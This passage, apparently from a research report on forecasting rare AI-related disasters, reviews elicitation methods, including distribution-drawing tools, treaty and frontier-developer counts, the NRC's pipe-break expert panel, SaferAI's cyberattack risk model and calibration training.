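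Each person used one of four tools. With "click-and-drag", people placed points on a chart and the software joined them with lines. The other three tools gave people a slider for every bar, a text box for every bar, or a ready-made bell curve with three handles. Crosetto and De Haan built the bell-curve tool as a close imitation of Metaculus's interface, because Metaculus had not given them enough detail to copy it exactly. They scored each person's copy of the target as 100% minus the total difference between the two.

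| Tool | 7 bars | 15 bars | 30 bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-and-drag | 68.5% | 61.6% | 51.8% |
| One slider per bar | 70.5% | 52.3% | 25.7% |
| One text box per bar | 64.5% | 43.3% | 20.0% |
| Bell curve with handles | 48.3% | 46.5% | 47.5% |

Click-and-drag was the best tool overall. The column for seven bars matters most for small counts. There, plain sliders did slightly better than click-and-drag, and the bell curve came last by a wide margin. The bell curve scored low partly because most users barely tried. It started with a shape already on the screen, so people earned money even if they did nothing, and 98% of its users made little or no effort on more than three of the screens. The two who kept trying reached 67%. Metaculus users have much longer than 45 seconds and can combine several curves, so they would probably do better than the workers.

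Crosetto and De Haan also asked everyone to forecast New York's temperature on 4 July 2022, two weeks ahead. The groups had no obvious reason to differ in their uncertainty, but their 95% intervals were 23 degrees Fahrenheit wide with click-and-drag, 42 with the bell curve, 56 with sliders and 66 with text boxes. Of the people who used sliders, 8.5% put all their probability in a single bar, as did 6.7% of those who used text boxes. Nobody did so with click-and-drag or the bell curve, which make smooth shapes easy to draw.

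A single-bar forecast is plainly overconfident for a temperature, but it would be much closer to the truth for AI disasters, since the Poisson forecast has 98.2% of its probability on zero and one. Crosetto and De Haan suggest that sliders and text boxes would do better than the bell curve on a target with all its probability in two bars, but they didn't test such a target.

In *Lay Understanding of Probability Distributions* (Goldstein and Rothschild, 2014), participants watched a rapid series of numbers, then either answered direct questions about them, such as their average, or built the distribution by placing 100 virtual balls in bins. Averages and ranges calculated from the balls were more accurate than the direct answers, both for individuals and for the group. But each ball represents 1%, so this tool, like MATCH with its 20 chips, is too coarse to express a 0.11% chance of three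 or more disasters.

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment*, divided the full range of possible answers into intervals and asked people for the probability of each. In three experiments, the ranges calculated from these probabilities were less overconfident than the 90% ranges that people gave directly. People who had used the intervals first also gave better direct ranges afterwards. The remedy works by making people consider answers they would otherwise have ignored. This widens a forecast of a price in both directions, but a forecast of a count near zero can only widen upwards. The remedy therefore raises the forecast probability of a disaster whether or not the original figure was too low.

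Surveys of inflation expectations show that changing the bins can change the answers. The New York Federal Reserve, for example, asks people for the probability that inflation will fall within each of several fixed ranges. Christoph Becker, Peter Duersch and Thomas Eife changed the ranges for such questions in two large experiments. When they shifted the scale, forecasts shifted with it, and when they stretched or compressed it, forecasts became wider or narrower. The average forecast could move by several percentage points.

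The way a question is asked doesn't always matter much. In *A Bayesian Cognition Approach to Improve Data Visualization*, Kim, Walls and colleagues (2019) studied how people change their beliefs about a proportion after seeing survey data, and their main findings held across several ways of asking. In the first study, 50 people gave the most likely proportion and then the chance that the true one was within a quarter of that value on either side. This works for an estimate of 20%, which gives an interval from 15% to 25%, but an estimate of zero gives an interval from zero to zero.

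Crosetto and De Haan's copying task could fill the gap if the target were a count forecast, such as 81.9%, 16.4%, 1.6% and 0.1% for counts starting at zero. The task would need a different measure of accuracy, because a participant who gave no probability to counts above one, and added it to the count of zero instead, would still score 96.5% on the current measure.

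## Counts that already stand above zero: frontier developers and treaty signatories

By October 2026, twenty states and the European Union had signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, so a forecaster who predicts the number of signatories at the end of 2027 starts from 21. The number of frontier developers is also above zero, ranging from 2 to 22 depending on the definition. With counts like these, people often know who might join next. A researcher can ask for the new total, the number of additions, or the chance that each candidate joins, and the answers may be inconsistent.

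### From two developers to twenty-two

Regulators usually define a frontier model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, and California's law sets one of 10^26. In mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, listed 33 models above the European threshold. Twelve companies had made them, and eight were OpenAI's. Only xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above the Californian threshold, and Epoch labelled the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. Another eight models had no estimate.

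Even the current value of this count is uncertain. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training data size or training time for several of their largest models. Epoch estimates some models' compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch checked it on models with known compute. Epoch also listed 22 models that it believed were below 10^25 but could not rule out that they were above it.

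California's law, SB 53, adds a revenue test. According to the California Department of Technology, a frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. An earlier version of the bill set that figure at $100 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Most of the law's requirements apply only to large frontier developers.

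When the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the law that October, outside analysts put only a few models above the threshold. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, but also states that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs and that no current model meets it. If that were true, the law would probably cover nobody. Epoch's estimate of Grok 3's training compute was already 4.6 times the threshold, so Brookings' estimate of the number of companies is more believable than its claim about models.

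Other lists use different criteria. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) names five companies that published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with published policies, and twenty that promised to write one under commitments first made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, plus xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act.

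| Definition | Number of developers |
|---|---|
| Has a model estimated above 10^26 FLOP (Epoch AI, mid-2025) | 2 |
| Published or updated a fuller safety framework (Future of Life Institute, July 2026) | 5 |
| Falls under SB 53 (Brookings) | 5 to 8 |
| Has a model estimated above 10^25 FLOP (Epoch AI, mid-2025) | 12 |
| Has published a frontier safety policy (METR) | 12 |
| Made the Seoul commitments (METR) | 20 |
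| Signed the EU code (European Commission, September 2026) | 21, or 22 with xAI |

The longest list omits some companies that appear on the shorter ones. Of the twelve companies on Epoch's list, only Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI have signed any of the EU code, while the signatories include Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company. A forecaster who took 21 as the current number of frontier developers would start with a number about three or four times too high for a question about SB 53.

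The definition may also change before a question resolves. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the state's definitions. If legislators raised the threshold to 10^27, the count could fall without any company leaving the business.

### Forecasts of models, not companies

Published forecasts mostly concern the number of models, which is easier to extrapolate than the number of companies. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, assumed that the compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year. They allotted 40% of it to training released models (30% from 2027), and divided that share among large and small models in the same pattern as in 2017 to 2023. They ran this simulation 1,000 times with varying inputs. These are the medians, with 90% intervals in brackets:

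| Models | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, all released by the end of the year | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, all released by the end of the year | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model, released that year | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

Whether there is growth to forecast depends on the threshold. The total number of models above a fixed threshold can only rise, because a model that passes it counts forever. When the threshold instead moves with the largest model, the number that pass it each year stays near 15.

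The range for 10^26 also shows how much the models depend on one another. If 24 models were expected and each arrived independently, the Poisson distribution would give a 90% interval of about 16 to 32. Kumar and Manning's interval is wider because one uncertain input, such as the growth of compute, affects all the models at once.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside the 90% interval. But they had fitted it to data from 2017 to 2023, which included the test years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. Its cautious and aggressive scenarios give 10 and 80. Both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch's database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between forecasts based on separate data would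 be.

Epoch also asked 13 of its staff for the median and the 10% and 90% quantiles of a related count, the number of models in 2027 with more than a tenth of the largest model's compute. The average answer was close to Epoch's chosen trend. This agreement offers only limited reassurance, because the staff probably knew the trend and may have started from it.

Dividing the number of models by the average number per company gives an estimate of the number of companies. Epoch's 33 models came from 12 companies, an average of 2.75 each, so 24 models would mean about nine companies, and the interval of 12 to 38 models would mean roughly four to 14. This estimate is crude because a few companies release far more models than the rest. Stanford HAI counts 19 notable models from OpenAI in 2025 and 12 from Google.

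### Ten countries left to sign

The treaty count is much cleaner. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, and its AI convention requires governments to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* gives these dates, as of 23 October 2026:

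| Date of signature | Signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, UK, US, European Union | 10 |
| 5 November 2024 | Montenegro | 11 |
| 11 February 2025 | Canada, Japan | 13 |
| 27 February 2025 | Liechtenstein | 14 |
| 27 March 2025 | Switzerland | 15 |
| 15 May 2025 | Ukraine | 16 |
| 2 September 2025 | Uruguay | 17 |
| 9 December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina | 18 |
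| 27 January 2026 | Armenia | 19 |
| 8 May 2026 | North Macedonia | 20 |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania | 21 |

A signature expresses an intention, and a state is bound only after it ratifies. Only the EU has ratified, on 15 May 2026. The convention takes effect three to four months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not one, so four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from members. The starting count is therefore 1 for a question about "parties", 21 for one about "signatories", and 47 for one about countries that have signed directly or through the EU.

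The count also can't exceed 58 until the convention is in force, because only the parties that drafted it can sign before then. According to the Council of Europe, these were its 46 members, five observer states, six other countries and the EU. Of the 37 that have not signed, 27 are EU member states. They probably won't, because the EU signed for the bloc on the first day and none of its members has signed separately.

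That leaves ten realistic candidates: Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye among the members, and Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru among the others.

Treaty signatures are rarely withdrawn. The renunciations column in the Dutch database is empty, and when the United States announced in 2002 that it would not join the International Criminal Court, the UN kept the US signature on its list. Company pledges are less durable. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories, but there were 21 in September 2026. Accexible, the first name on the European Commission's list in April 2026, was gone by September. A forecast that includes 18 is therefore a mistake for the treaty but sensible for the code.

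### The total or the additions

The 21 signatures are a better anchor than the example risks in the extinction survey, because the total is very unlikely to fall below 21. But forecasters may stay too close to that number. Suppose a forecaster believes that four more countries will sign by the end of 2027, for a total of 25, but answers 24 because of the pull of the current value. The error is only 4% of the total but a quarter of the expected change.

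Asking for additions makes this error visible but may not remove it. The lowest possible answer is now zero, and if zero anchors the forecaster as strongly as 21 did, they will make the same mistake by saying three instead of four. The researcher could also show the record of additions, which was seven in the year after the opening day and four in the next. Those figures would anchor people too, but to a rate of change. Nobody seems to have tested whether forecasts of treaty membership improve this way.

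Only ten candidates are left, so a rate of four new signatories a year is probably too high. It would add about 4.8 countries between late October 2026 and the end of 2027. In the year to 23 October 2026, four of the 14 candidates that had not yet signed did so. If each of the other ten has the same yearly chance, each has a 33% chance of signing by the end of 2027, and the expected number of additions is 3.3. Even this may be too high, because these ten have passed up every opportunity to sign for two years. A forecaster could reasonably give each a 20% chance and expect two additions.

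### Adding up ten names

Expected numbers can be added whether or not the countries influence one another. If ten countries each have a 20% chance of signing, the expected number of signatures is two. The chance that nobody signs does depend on how their decisions are related. If the ten decide independently, it is 0.8^10, or 10.7%. If they all make the same decision, it is 80%, with a 20% chance that all ten sign.

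Real governments are probably somewhere in between. The fourth column of the table assumes a 25% chance of a favourable climate, perhaps because the convention enters into force early. Each country has a 50% chance of signing in that climate and a 10% chance otherwise, which averages to 20%.

| New signatories | Independent | Two blocs of five | Shared climate | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
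| 0 | 10.7% | 64.0% | 26.2% | 80.0% |
| 1 or 2 | 57.0% | 0% | 44.9% | 0% |
| 3 or 4 | 28.9% | 0% | 13.2% | 0% |
| 5 or more | 3.3% | 36.0% | 15.7% | 20.0% |
| Expected number | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The ten percentages are the same in all four forecasts, so the questions must also cover dependence. They could do this in pairs, for example by asking for the chance that Türkiye signs if Serbia does. Under independence the answer is still 20%, and with the shared climate it is 35%. But ten countries make 45 pairs, which is too many for most surveys.

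Asking one extra question, "What is the chance that none of the ten signs?", takes much less work. An answer near 11% suggests independence, and one near 26% suggests a moderate shared influence. The researcher can also ask what the shared influence might be, and then ask for each country's chance of signing with and without it.

The signatures seem somewhat dependent on each other, as 21 of them fell on only 11 days. Most of this clustering comes from the opening ceremony, which can't happen again, but Canada and Japan also signed together. The extreme case would be EU members starting to sign separately, which could raise the total by up to 27 in a short time.

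Dependence between developers can be positive or negative. Plentiful investment or chips would help every candidate at once, but when one company buys another, the acquired company may drop off the list. A merger can also add a developer under SB 53, because affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold.

### Why naming the parts raises the total

Even when the forecaster handles dependence correctly, ten separate answers may add up to more than the same person would give for the whole. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained why in 1994, in what they called support theory. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has a certain "support", meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If s(A) is the support for A, then

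judged probability of A rather than B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking a description (naming its parts) tends to raise its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes the named ones more vivid. Suppose "at least one country will sign" has a support of 3 and "none will" has 2. The judged chance of a signature is 3/5, or 60%. If the researcher instead describes the same event as "Serbia, Peru or some other country will sign", and these have supports of 1.5, 1 and 2, the total is 4.5 and the judged chance rises to 4.5/6.5, or 69%.

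In one experiment, Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students about the cause of death of a randomly chosen American. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave it 58% on average. Others gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, which adds up to 73%. Unnatural causes, such as accidents and homicide, got 32% when judged as a whole and a total of 53% when judged in parts.

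Unpacking improved the estimate for natural causes but worsened the one for unnatural causes. Natural causes accounted for about 92% of deaths, so 73% was closer to the truth than 58%. The 32% for unnatural causes was already about four times too high, and naming the parts raised it further.

With causes of death, a researcher can notice the problem because the shares must add up to 100%. Ten countries' chances of signing can add up to anything between 0% and 1,000%, so inflated answers would not look wrong. If unpacking inflated them by the same ratio as the natural causes, 73/58, each country's 20% would become about 25%. The expected number of signatories would rise from 2 to 2.5, and the chance that no country signs, if they decide independently, would fall from 10.7% to 5.6%.

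Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky revised the theory in 1997, arguing that naming the parts within one question raises the total by less than having people judge each part separately. This suggests a compromise for the treaty. The researcher could list the ten names as a reminder and then ask for a single number: "How many of these will sign by the end of 2027?"

### What a list leaves out

Naming candidates has the opposite effect on those the researcher forgets. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram of possible reasons a car won't start. It had six named branches, such as the battery and the ignition system, and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch, and gave 7.8 to the seventh.

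Another group saw the diagram without the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. People with the full diagram had given those three branches a total of 39.0 failures, so the second group should have put 46.8 under "all other problems", but they put 14.0. When the researchers instead removed the battery, the fuel system and other engine faults, the figure should have been 61.1, but it was 22.7. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it into two smaller ones.

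This matters more for developers than for the treaty. Until the convention enters into force, the researcher can list every country allowed to sign it, but nobody can list every company that might build a frontier model. xAI and Mistral, both among the twelve on Epoch's list, did not exist at the start of 2023. A careful list from that date would have included them only under "any other company", and the car experiment suggests forecasters would have given that entry far too little weight.

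The case for a list is strongest when forecasters know something about each name. Serbia, for example, is now the only Western Balkan member of the Council of Europe that has not signed, which someone asked only for a total might never consider. Asking about each name separately also produces ten outcomes to score instead of one, so a researcher learns sooner who forecasts well. If two forecasters disagree about the total, their answers for each country show where they disagree.

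Long lists of unlikely candidates are the main danger. If yes-or-no questions pull answers a quarter of the way towards 50%, someone who believes each EU member state has a 1% chance of signing separately will report 13.3%. Over 27 countries, the expected number of signatures rises from 0.27 to 3.6, more than the ten realistic candidates contribute together. It would be better to ask a single question about whether any EU member state will sign separately and, if so, how many.

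## Rates for events never seen: pipe breaks in nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted to know how often the largest cooling pipe in a reactor would break, but none had ever broken, so it asked 12 specialists. For the most common type of American reactor, their combined median was about one break in 800 million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year). According to the NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008), the specialists estimated yearly rates instead of counts, mostly by comparing each kind of break with one that a colleague had already calculated.

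### Why the record was not enough

In a loss-of-coolant accident, a reactor's cooling circuit leaks faster than the plant's normal pumps can replace the water. American rules required emergency cooling for the worst case, a complete break of the largest pipe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was considering rules based on a smaller break, so it needed a rate for breaks of each size.

Earlier estimates depended heavily on the data behind them. In 1975, when the industry had fewer than 200 reactor-years of experience, a government study used failure rates from oil and gas pipelines to estimate 300 large breaks per million reactor-years. A 1999 study estimated 3.6 per million for the most common type of reactor. It multiplied the observed rate of small leaks by the chance that a leaking pipe goes on to break. It set that chance at 2.5 divided by the pipe's diameter in millimetres, with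 a minimum of 1%. The formula was based on fatigue cracks, but some pipes break without leaking first. At the Surry plant in 1986, flowing water wore away an 18-inch feedwater pipe until it burst.

Past rates can also go out of date. In the early 1980s, a form of cracking spread through boiling-water reactors, and for about four years inspectors found it roughly ten times as often as before. Then the plants adopted remedies, and the rate fell below its pre-1980 level. Computer models of cracking were sensitive to their assumptions. Changing the assumed toughness of the steel around a crack could change the calculated chance of failure by a factor of 100,000.

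### What a record with no events can show

If events occur at a yearly rate of λ, the Poisson probability of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). This probability is 5% when λ is −ln(0.05)/T, or about 3/T, which is the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate after T years with no events.

Bill Galyean, one of the 12 panelists, counted 2,647 American reactor-years up to April 2003 without a pipe break large enough to qualify. The upper bound on the rate is therefore 0.0011 a year, or one accident in about 880 reactor-years. To lower the bound to the panel's average rate for the very largest break, the industry would need about 100 million reactor-years without one.

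A single best estimate requires a prior, which is a probability distribution for the rate before anyone looks at the record. Statisticians often use the Gamma(a, b) distribution, which behaves like a imaginary events in b imaginary years. After T years with no events, the average rate is a/(b + T), and the chance of at least one event in the next year is

1 − ((b + T)/(b + T + 1))^a

Galyean's estimate was 0.5 divided by about 2,600, which corresponds to a = 0.5 and b = 0. With a = 1, the estimate would have been twice as high.

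The same arithmetic applies to AI disasters. On a strict reading of the OECD's definition there have been none, so a forecaster who starts counting at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 has an empty record of four years. The upper bound is about 0.75 disasters a year, or a 53% chance of at least one next year. The best estimate depends on the prior:

| Prior | Average yearly rate | Chance of a disaster next year | Chance within four years |
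|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5, b = 0 | 0.125 | 10.6% | 29.3% |
| a = 1, b = 0 | 0.25 | 20% | 50% |
| a = 1, b = 16 | 0.05 | 4.8% | 16.7% |

Statisticians use both of the first two priors when they want to assume as little as possible, yet one gives almost twice the chance of the other. That is a larger shift than in the Delphi arithmetic, where going from two bins to seven raised the stated chance of a disaster from 26.1% to 35.0%. A longer record would not shrink this ratio, because the average rate with a = 1 is always double the rate with a = 0.5. Starting the count in 2012, when deep learning took off, would lower the first two chances for next year to 3.4% and 6.7%.

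### Comparing each break with a base case

The NRC first tried its method on its own staff, who filled in the questionnaire alone and gave worse answers as a result. Many of them also found it too hard to forecast 35 years ahead in one step. For the real study, the NRC therefore interviewed each expert for a full day and asked about plants that were 25, 40 and 60 years old.

It drew up a list of 55 qualified people, approached 25 and chose 12, each with at least 25 years of experience. The 12 included employees of the reactor builder Westinghouse and the power company Exelon, a Swedish regulator, a German safety researcher, and several consultants.

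Their training began with a talk about biases, including anchoring. They then practised on questions about the health of older American men, giving a middle value, a lower bound and an upper bound for each answer. The truth was meant to have a 5% chance of being below the lower bound and a 5% chance of being above the upper one, so a well-calibrated person's ranges would contain it 90% of the time. Some of the NRC's own team joined in.

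| Question | Ranges that contained the true answer |
|---|---|
| Number of American men aged 65 or over | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| How many per 1,000 of them had each of six conditions, such as diabetes | 55 of 90 (61%) |
| Ratio of the rates at 45 to 64 to those at 65 and over | 69 of 96 (72%) |
| Ratio of the rates under 45 to those at 45 to 64 | 68 of 96 (71%) |

The NRC took the better results for ratios as support for its main design choice, which was not to require an absolute rate from anyone. This evidence is weak because the ratio questions came last, so practice could explain the improvement, and the best result was for a plain number.

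For the real questions, the panel defined five base cases for pipes, each with a set size, material and type of damage. Four members calculated how often each case would lead to an accident. The others then judged how many times more or less often other breaks would happen than a base case. In the NRC's example, an expert compares the pipes that remove leftover heat after a shutdown with the main pipe carrying hot water out of the reactor. The expert's ratios for the six sizes of accident are 100, 50, 20, 10, 5 and 0. The last is zero because the heat-removal pipes are too narrow to cause the largest accident.

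The next table turns these ratios into rates. For illustration, the main pipe is assumed to cause one accident of at least the smallest size per million reactor-years. Each step up in size is assumed to divide the rate by 3.2, as Galyean assumed.

| Size of accident | Base case, per million reactor-years | Expert's ratio | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 50 | 16 |
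| 3 | 0.1 | 20 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.032 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 6 (largest) | 0.0032 | 0 | 0 |

A base case is an anchor that the researcher supplies on purpose. Engineers can use what they know about one cracked pipe to reason about another, whereas the example risks beside the odds in the extinction survey had no causal connection with extinction and gave respondents little to reason from. Experts may still adjust too little from a base case, and the NRC warned about this in its training.

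The base cases were also uncertain. Two of the four members worked mainly from operating records, and their rates for the smallest accidents were always within a factor of ten of each other. The two who used fracture models differed by a factor of ten million in their rates for one nozzle. One had assumed that the sleeve protecting the nozzle from sudden temperature changes had failed, and the other had assumed it was intact. When the first recalculated with an intact sleeve, the gap shrank to a factor of a thousand. Most panelists who used the base cases chose the ones based on operating records.

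### Quantiles of a rate

The bounds and middle values are the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. Unlike the LEAP panel's quantiles of a count, they don't bunch up at zero, since a rate can be as small as the expert likes. These are the combined results for pressurized-water reactors, the most common type, at 25 years of age:

| Hole at least this wide | 5% | Median | 95% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half an inch | 690 | 3,900 | 23,000 | 7,300 |
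| 3 inches | 0.21 | 3.4 | 61 | 16 |
| 7 inches | 0.014 | 0.31 | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| 31 inches | 0.000035 | 0.0012 | 0.081 | 0.029 |

All figures are accidents per million reactor-years. The 95% value is about 33 times the 5% value for the smallest hole and about 2,300 times for the largest.

An analyst needs the mean rate to calculate the probability of an accident from such a forecast. For 100 reactors over ten years, the mean gives a chance of about 1 in 34,000 that a 31-inch hole opens somewhere. The median would give 1 in 830,000, because it doesn't depend on how high the rates at the top of the range are.

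Only the estimates for the smallest accidents could be checked against experience. For boiling-water reactors, the panel's mean was less than 20% above the recorded rate. For pressurized-water reactors, it was about twice the recorded rate, mainly because the panelists expected a newer form of cracking to cause more failures. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the panelists had seen the record before they answered.

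### Correcting for overconfidence

The training results suggested that the experts' ranges would be too narrow, and the NRC tested several ways of widening them. The basic step is to treat a stated 90% range as having a smaller chance of containing the truth. With a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, an upper bound r times the median becomes r^c times the median. The exponent c is 1.95 if the range really covers 60%, and 2.44 if it covers 50%.

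Suppose an expert's upper bound is ten times the median. If ranges like this contain the true value only 50% of the time, correcting for that would raise the bound to 275 times the median. The mean would rise about 50-fold, even with the top 0.1% of the distribution cut off, as the NRC did. The NRC judged that the increases from correcting every expert this way were unsupportable.

It settled on a milder correction. It calculated the ratio of each expert's 95% value to their median, then raised any ratio below the panel's average to that average, leaving the medians unchanged. If an expert's ratio was 5 and the average was 15, the value that the expert had called the 95% mark would move to about the 84% mark, and the expert's mean would slightly more than double. If half the panel needed a correction of this size, the combined mean would rise by a factor of about 1.5.

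The NRC describes the effect on its means and 95% values as modest, but its training exercise could have justified a larger one. Over all four training questions, 69% of the experts' ranges contained the truth. If the experts were equally overconfident about pipes, an upper bound they put at ten times the median should have been about 42 times the median. They may have been less overconfident about pipes, because they knew far more about pipes than about cataracts and did best on the training question whose subject they knew best. Unlike some elicitation methods, the NRC's did not use the training scores to give some experts more weight than others.

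### Two ways to average experts

The method of averaging mattered more than any other choice in the analysis. The NRC used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates. When it tried the arithmetic mean instead, the combined means and 95% values were significantly higher.

Suppose five experts estimate 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 pipe breaks per million reactor-years. The geometric mean is 1 and the arithmetic mean is 22. The highest estimate accounts for most of the arithmetic mean. Without it, the arithmetic mean would fall to 2.8 and the geometric mean to 0.32.

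The NRC used the geometric mean because it assumed that each expert's estimate is the true rate multiplied by a random factor, which is as likely to double the rate as to halve it. Under that assumption, the geometric mean gives the best estimate of the true rate. It also lies close to the panel's median, so a single extreme answer cannot dominate it.

But suppose instead that each of the five experts has a one-in-five chance of being right. The probability of a break in a given reactor-year is then the arithmetic mean of their estimates, 22 in a million, and anyone who wants to minimize expected harm should use that. This assumption fits experts with different theories of how pipes fail better than the first one does. The Delphi study's use of means and LEAP's use of medians reflect a similar choice. The NRC did not recommend one set of rates for every use. When its staff proposed a new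 threshold for pipe size, they considered the results of all the methods.

### From broken pipes to cyberattacks

Researchers at SaferAI have adapted this kind of study to crimes committed with the help of AI. Their paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), breaks a type of cyberattack into four factors: the number of groups that attempt it, the attempts each group makes in a year, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage per successful attack. They credit nuclear engineers with the practice of asking experts for estimates when data are scarce, and also point to that industry's use of simulation, in which a computer draws a value for every factor thousands of times and collects the results.

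Attacks without AI are the baseline. The researchers estimate their probabilities from past incidents, then ask cybersecurity experts to review the estimates. In one check, they secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities given to one expert, who objected to all three. This shows that a reviewer can spot a bad figure, but a test of one reviewer is little evidence of how often reviewers do so.

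To measure the effect of AI, the researchers rank the tasks in a test of hacking or coding skill by difficulty. They then ask experts what each factor would be if an AI model could solve everything up to a certain task, but almost nothing harder. For the number of groups, the experts consider whether such a model would attract less skilled criminals. For attempts, they consider how much of the work the model would take over. Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. The experts then discuss and may revise their answers. Repeating this for about five levels of skill gives a curve that relates test scores to risk.

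An invented example shows how the factors combine:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 20 | 30 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of success over four steps | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 3% | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6% |
| Successful attacks per year | 6 | 27 |

The number of successful attacks rises 4.5-fold, although no factor more than doubles. Errors in the factors multiply in the same way. If yes-or-no questions pull answers a quarter of the way towards 50%, an expert who believes a step has a 10% chance of success will say 20%. Over four such steps, the estimated chance of a successful attack would be 16 times too high.

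The factors may also depend on one another. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not capture how a higher chance of success might attract more groups. Suppose AI will either help attackers only a little, leaving 10 groups with a 2% chance of success, or help them a lot, producing 50 groups with a 10% chance. If both are equally likely, the averages are the 30 groups and 6% in the table. Multiplying those averages by 15 attempts per group gives 27 successful attacks a year, but the expected number is 39.

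The simulation combines the experts by picking one at random for each run and using only that person's answers. The combined mean is therefore the arithmetic mean of the experts' means, the kind of average that gave the NRC its higher figures. As a result, one expert with much higher estimates than the others can account for most of the estimated risk.

### Whether AI has anything like a base case

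Engineers can compare the break rates of two pipes because steel cracks by the same laws in both, and those laws will still hold next year. AI incidents don't follow such stable laws, because companies replace their models every few months, criminals change their methods and defenders respond. Even a careful expert's estimate of the ratio of future attacks to last year's may therefore mean little.

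The nuclear estimates depended on human behavior as well as physics. The panel had to judge how well inspectors would find cracks and whether managers would stay careful. The NRC assumed that plants would run much as they had in the past, and it left out major changes in operation because their effects were too uncertain. The ratios were useful because the experts understood the comparison case, and ordinary cybercrime can provide such a case.

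The AI method also limits extrapolation by forecasting only 12 months ahead and tying each estimate to a level of skill instead of a date, so faster progress would not by itself make the curve wrong. Frequent crimes also allow checks that pipe breaks do not. For example, one of the models predicts many more ransomware attacks per group once AI systems master a certain hacking test, and security firms should be able to see whether that happens. But Murray and colleagues warn that attacks and AI models are changing at the same time, which makes it hard to say what caused a trend.

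These replies are much weaker for new kinds of disaster. Murray and colleagues mostly chose scenarios that were already common, and they argue that new ones will make up only a small part of the risk within a year. They say that rare, extreme losses need separate models. For biological weapons, they note that the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. By the rule of 3/T, ten years without an attack would put that bound at 0.3 attacks a year, which allows a 26% chance of at least one in the next year.

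## Calibration training: the Good Judgment Project and Cooke's test questions

Less than an hour of training made volunteers' forecasts of world events 6% to 12% more accurate in every year of a four-year tournament. A researcher who wants forecasts of AI disasters could train a panel the same way, or test the panel on questions with known answers and give the best scorers more weight. There is fair evidence for both methods when events have moderate probabilities, but much less when the chances are 1% or 0.1%, because checking such low forecasts takes hundreds or thousands of events.

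### Comparing probabilities with outcomes

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. To measure it, a researcher groups a person's forecasts by the stated probability and counts how many events in each group happened. Here is an invented record of 300 forecasts:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
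| 1% | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 100 | 14 | 14% |
| 40% | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| 70% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% |

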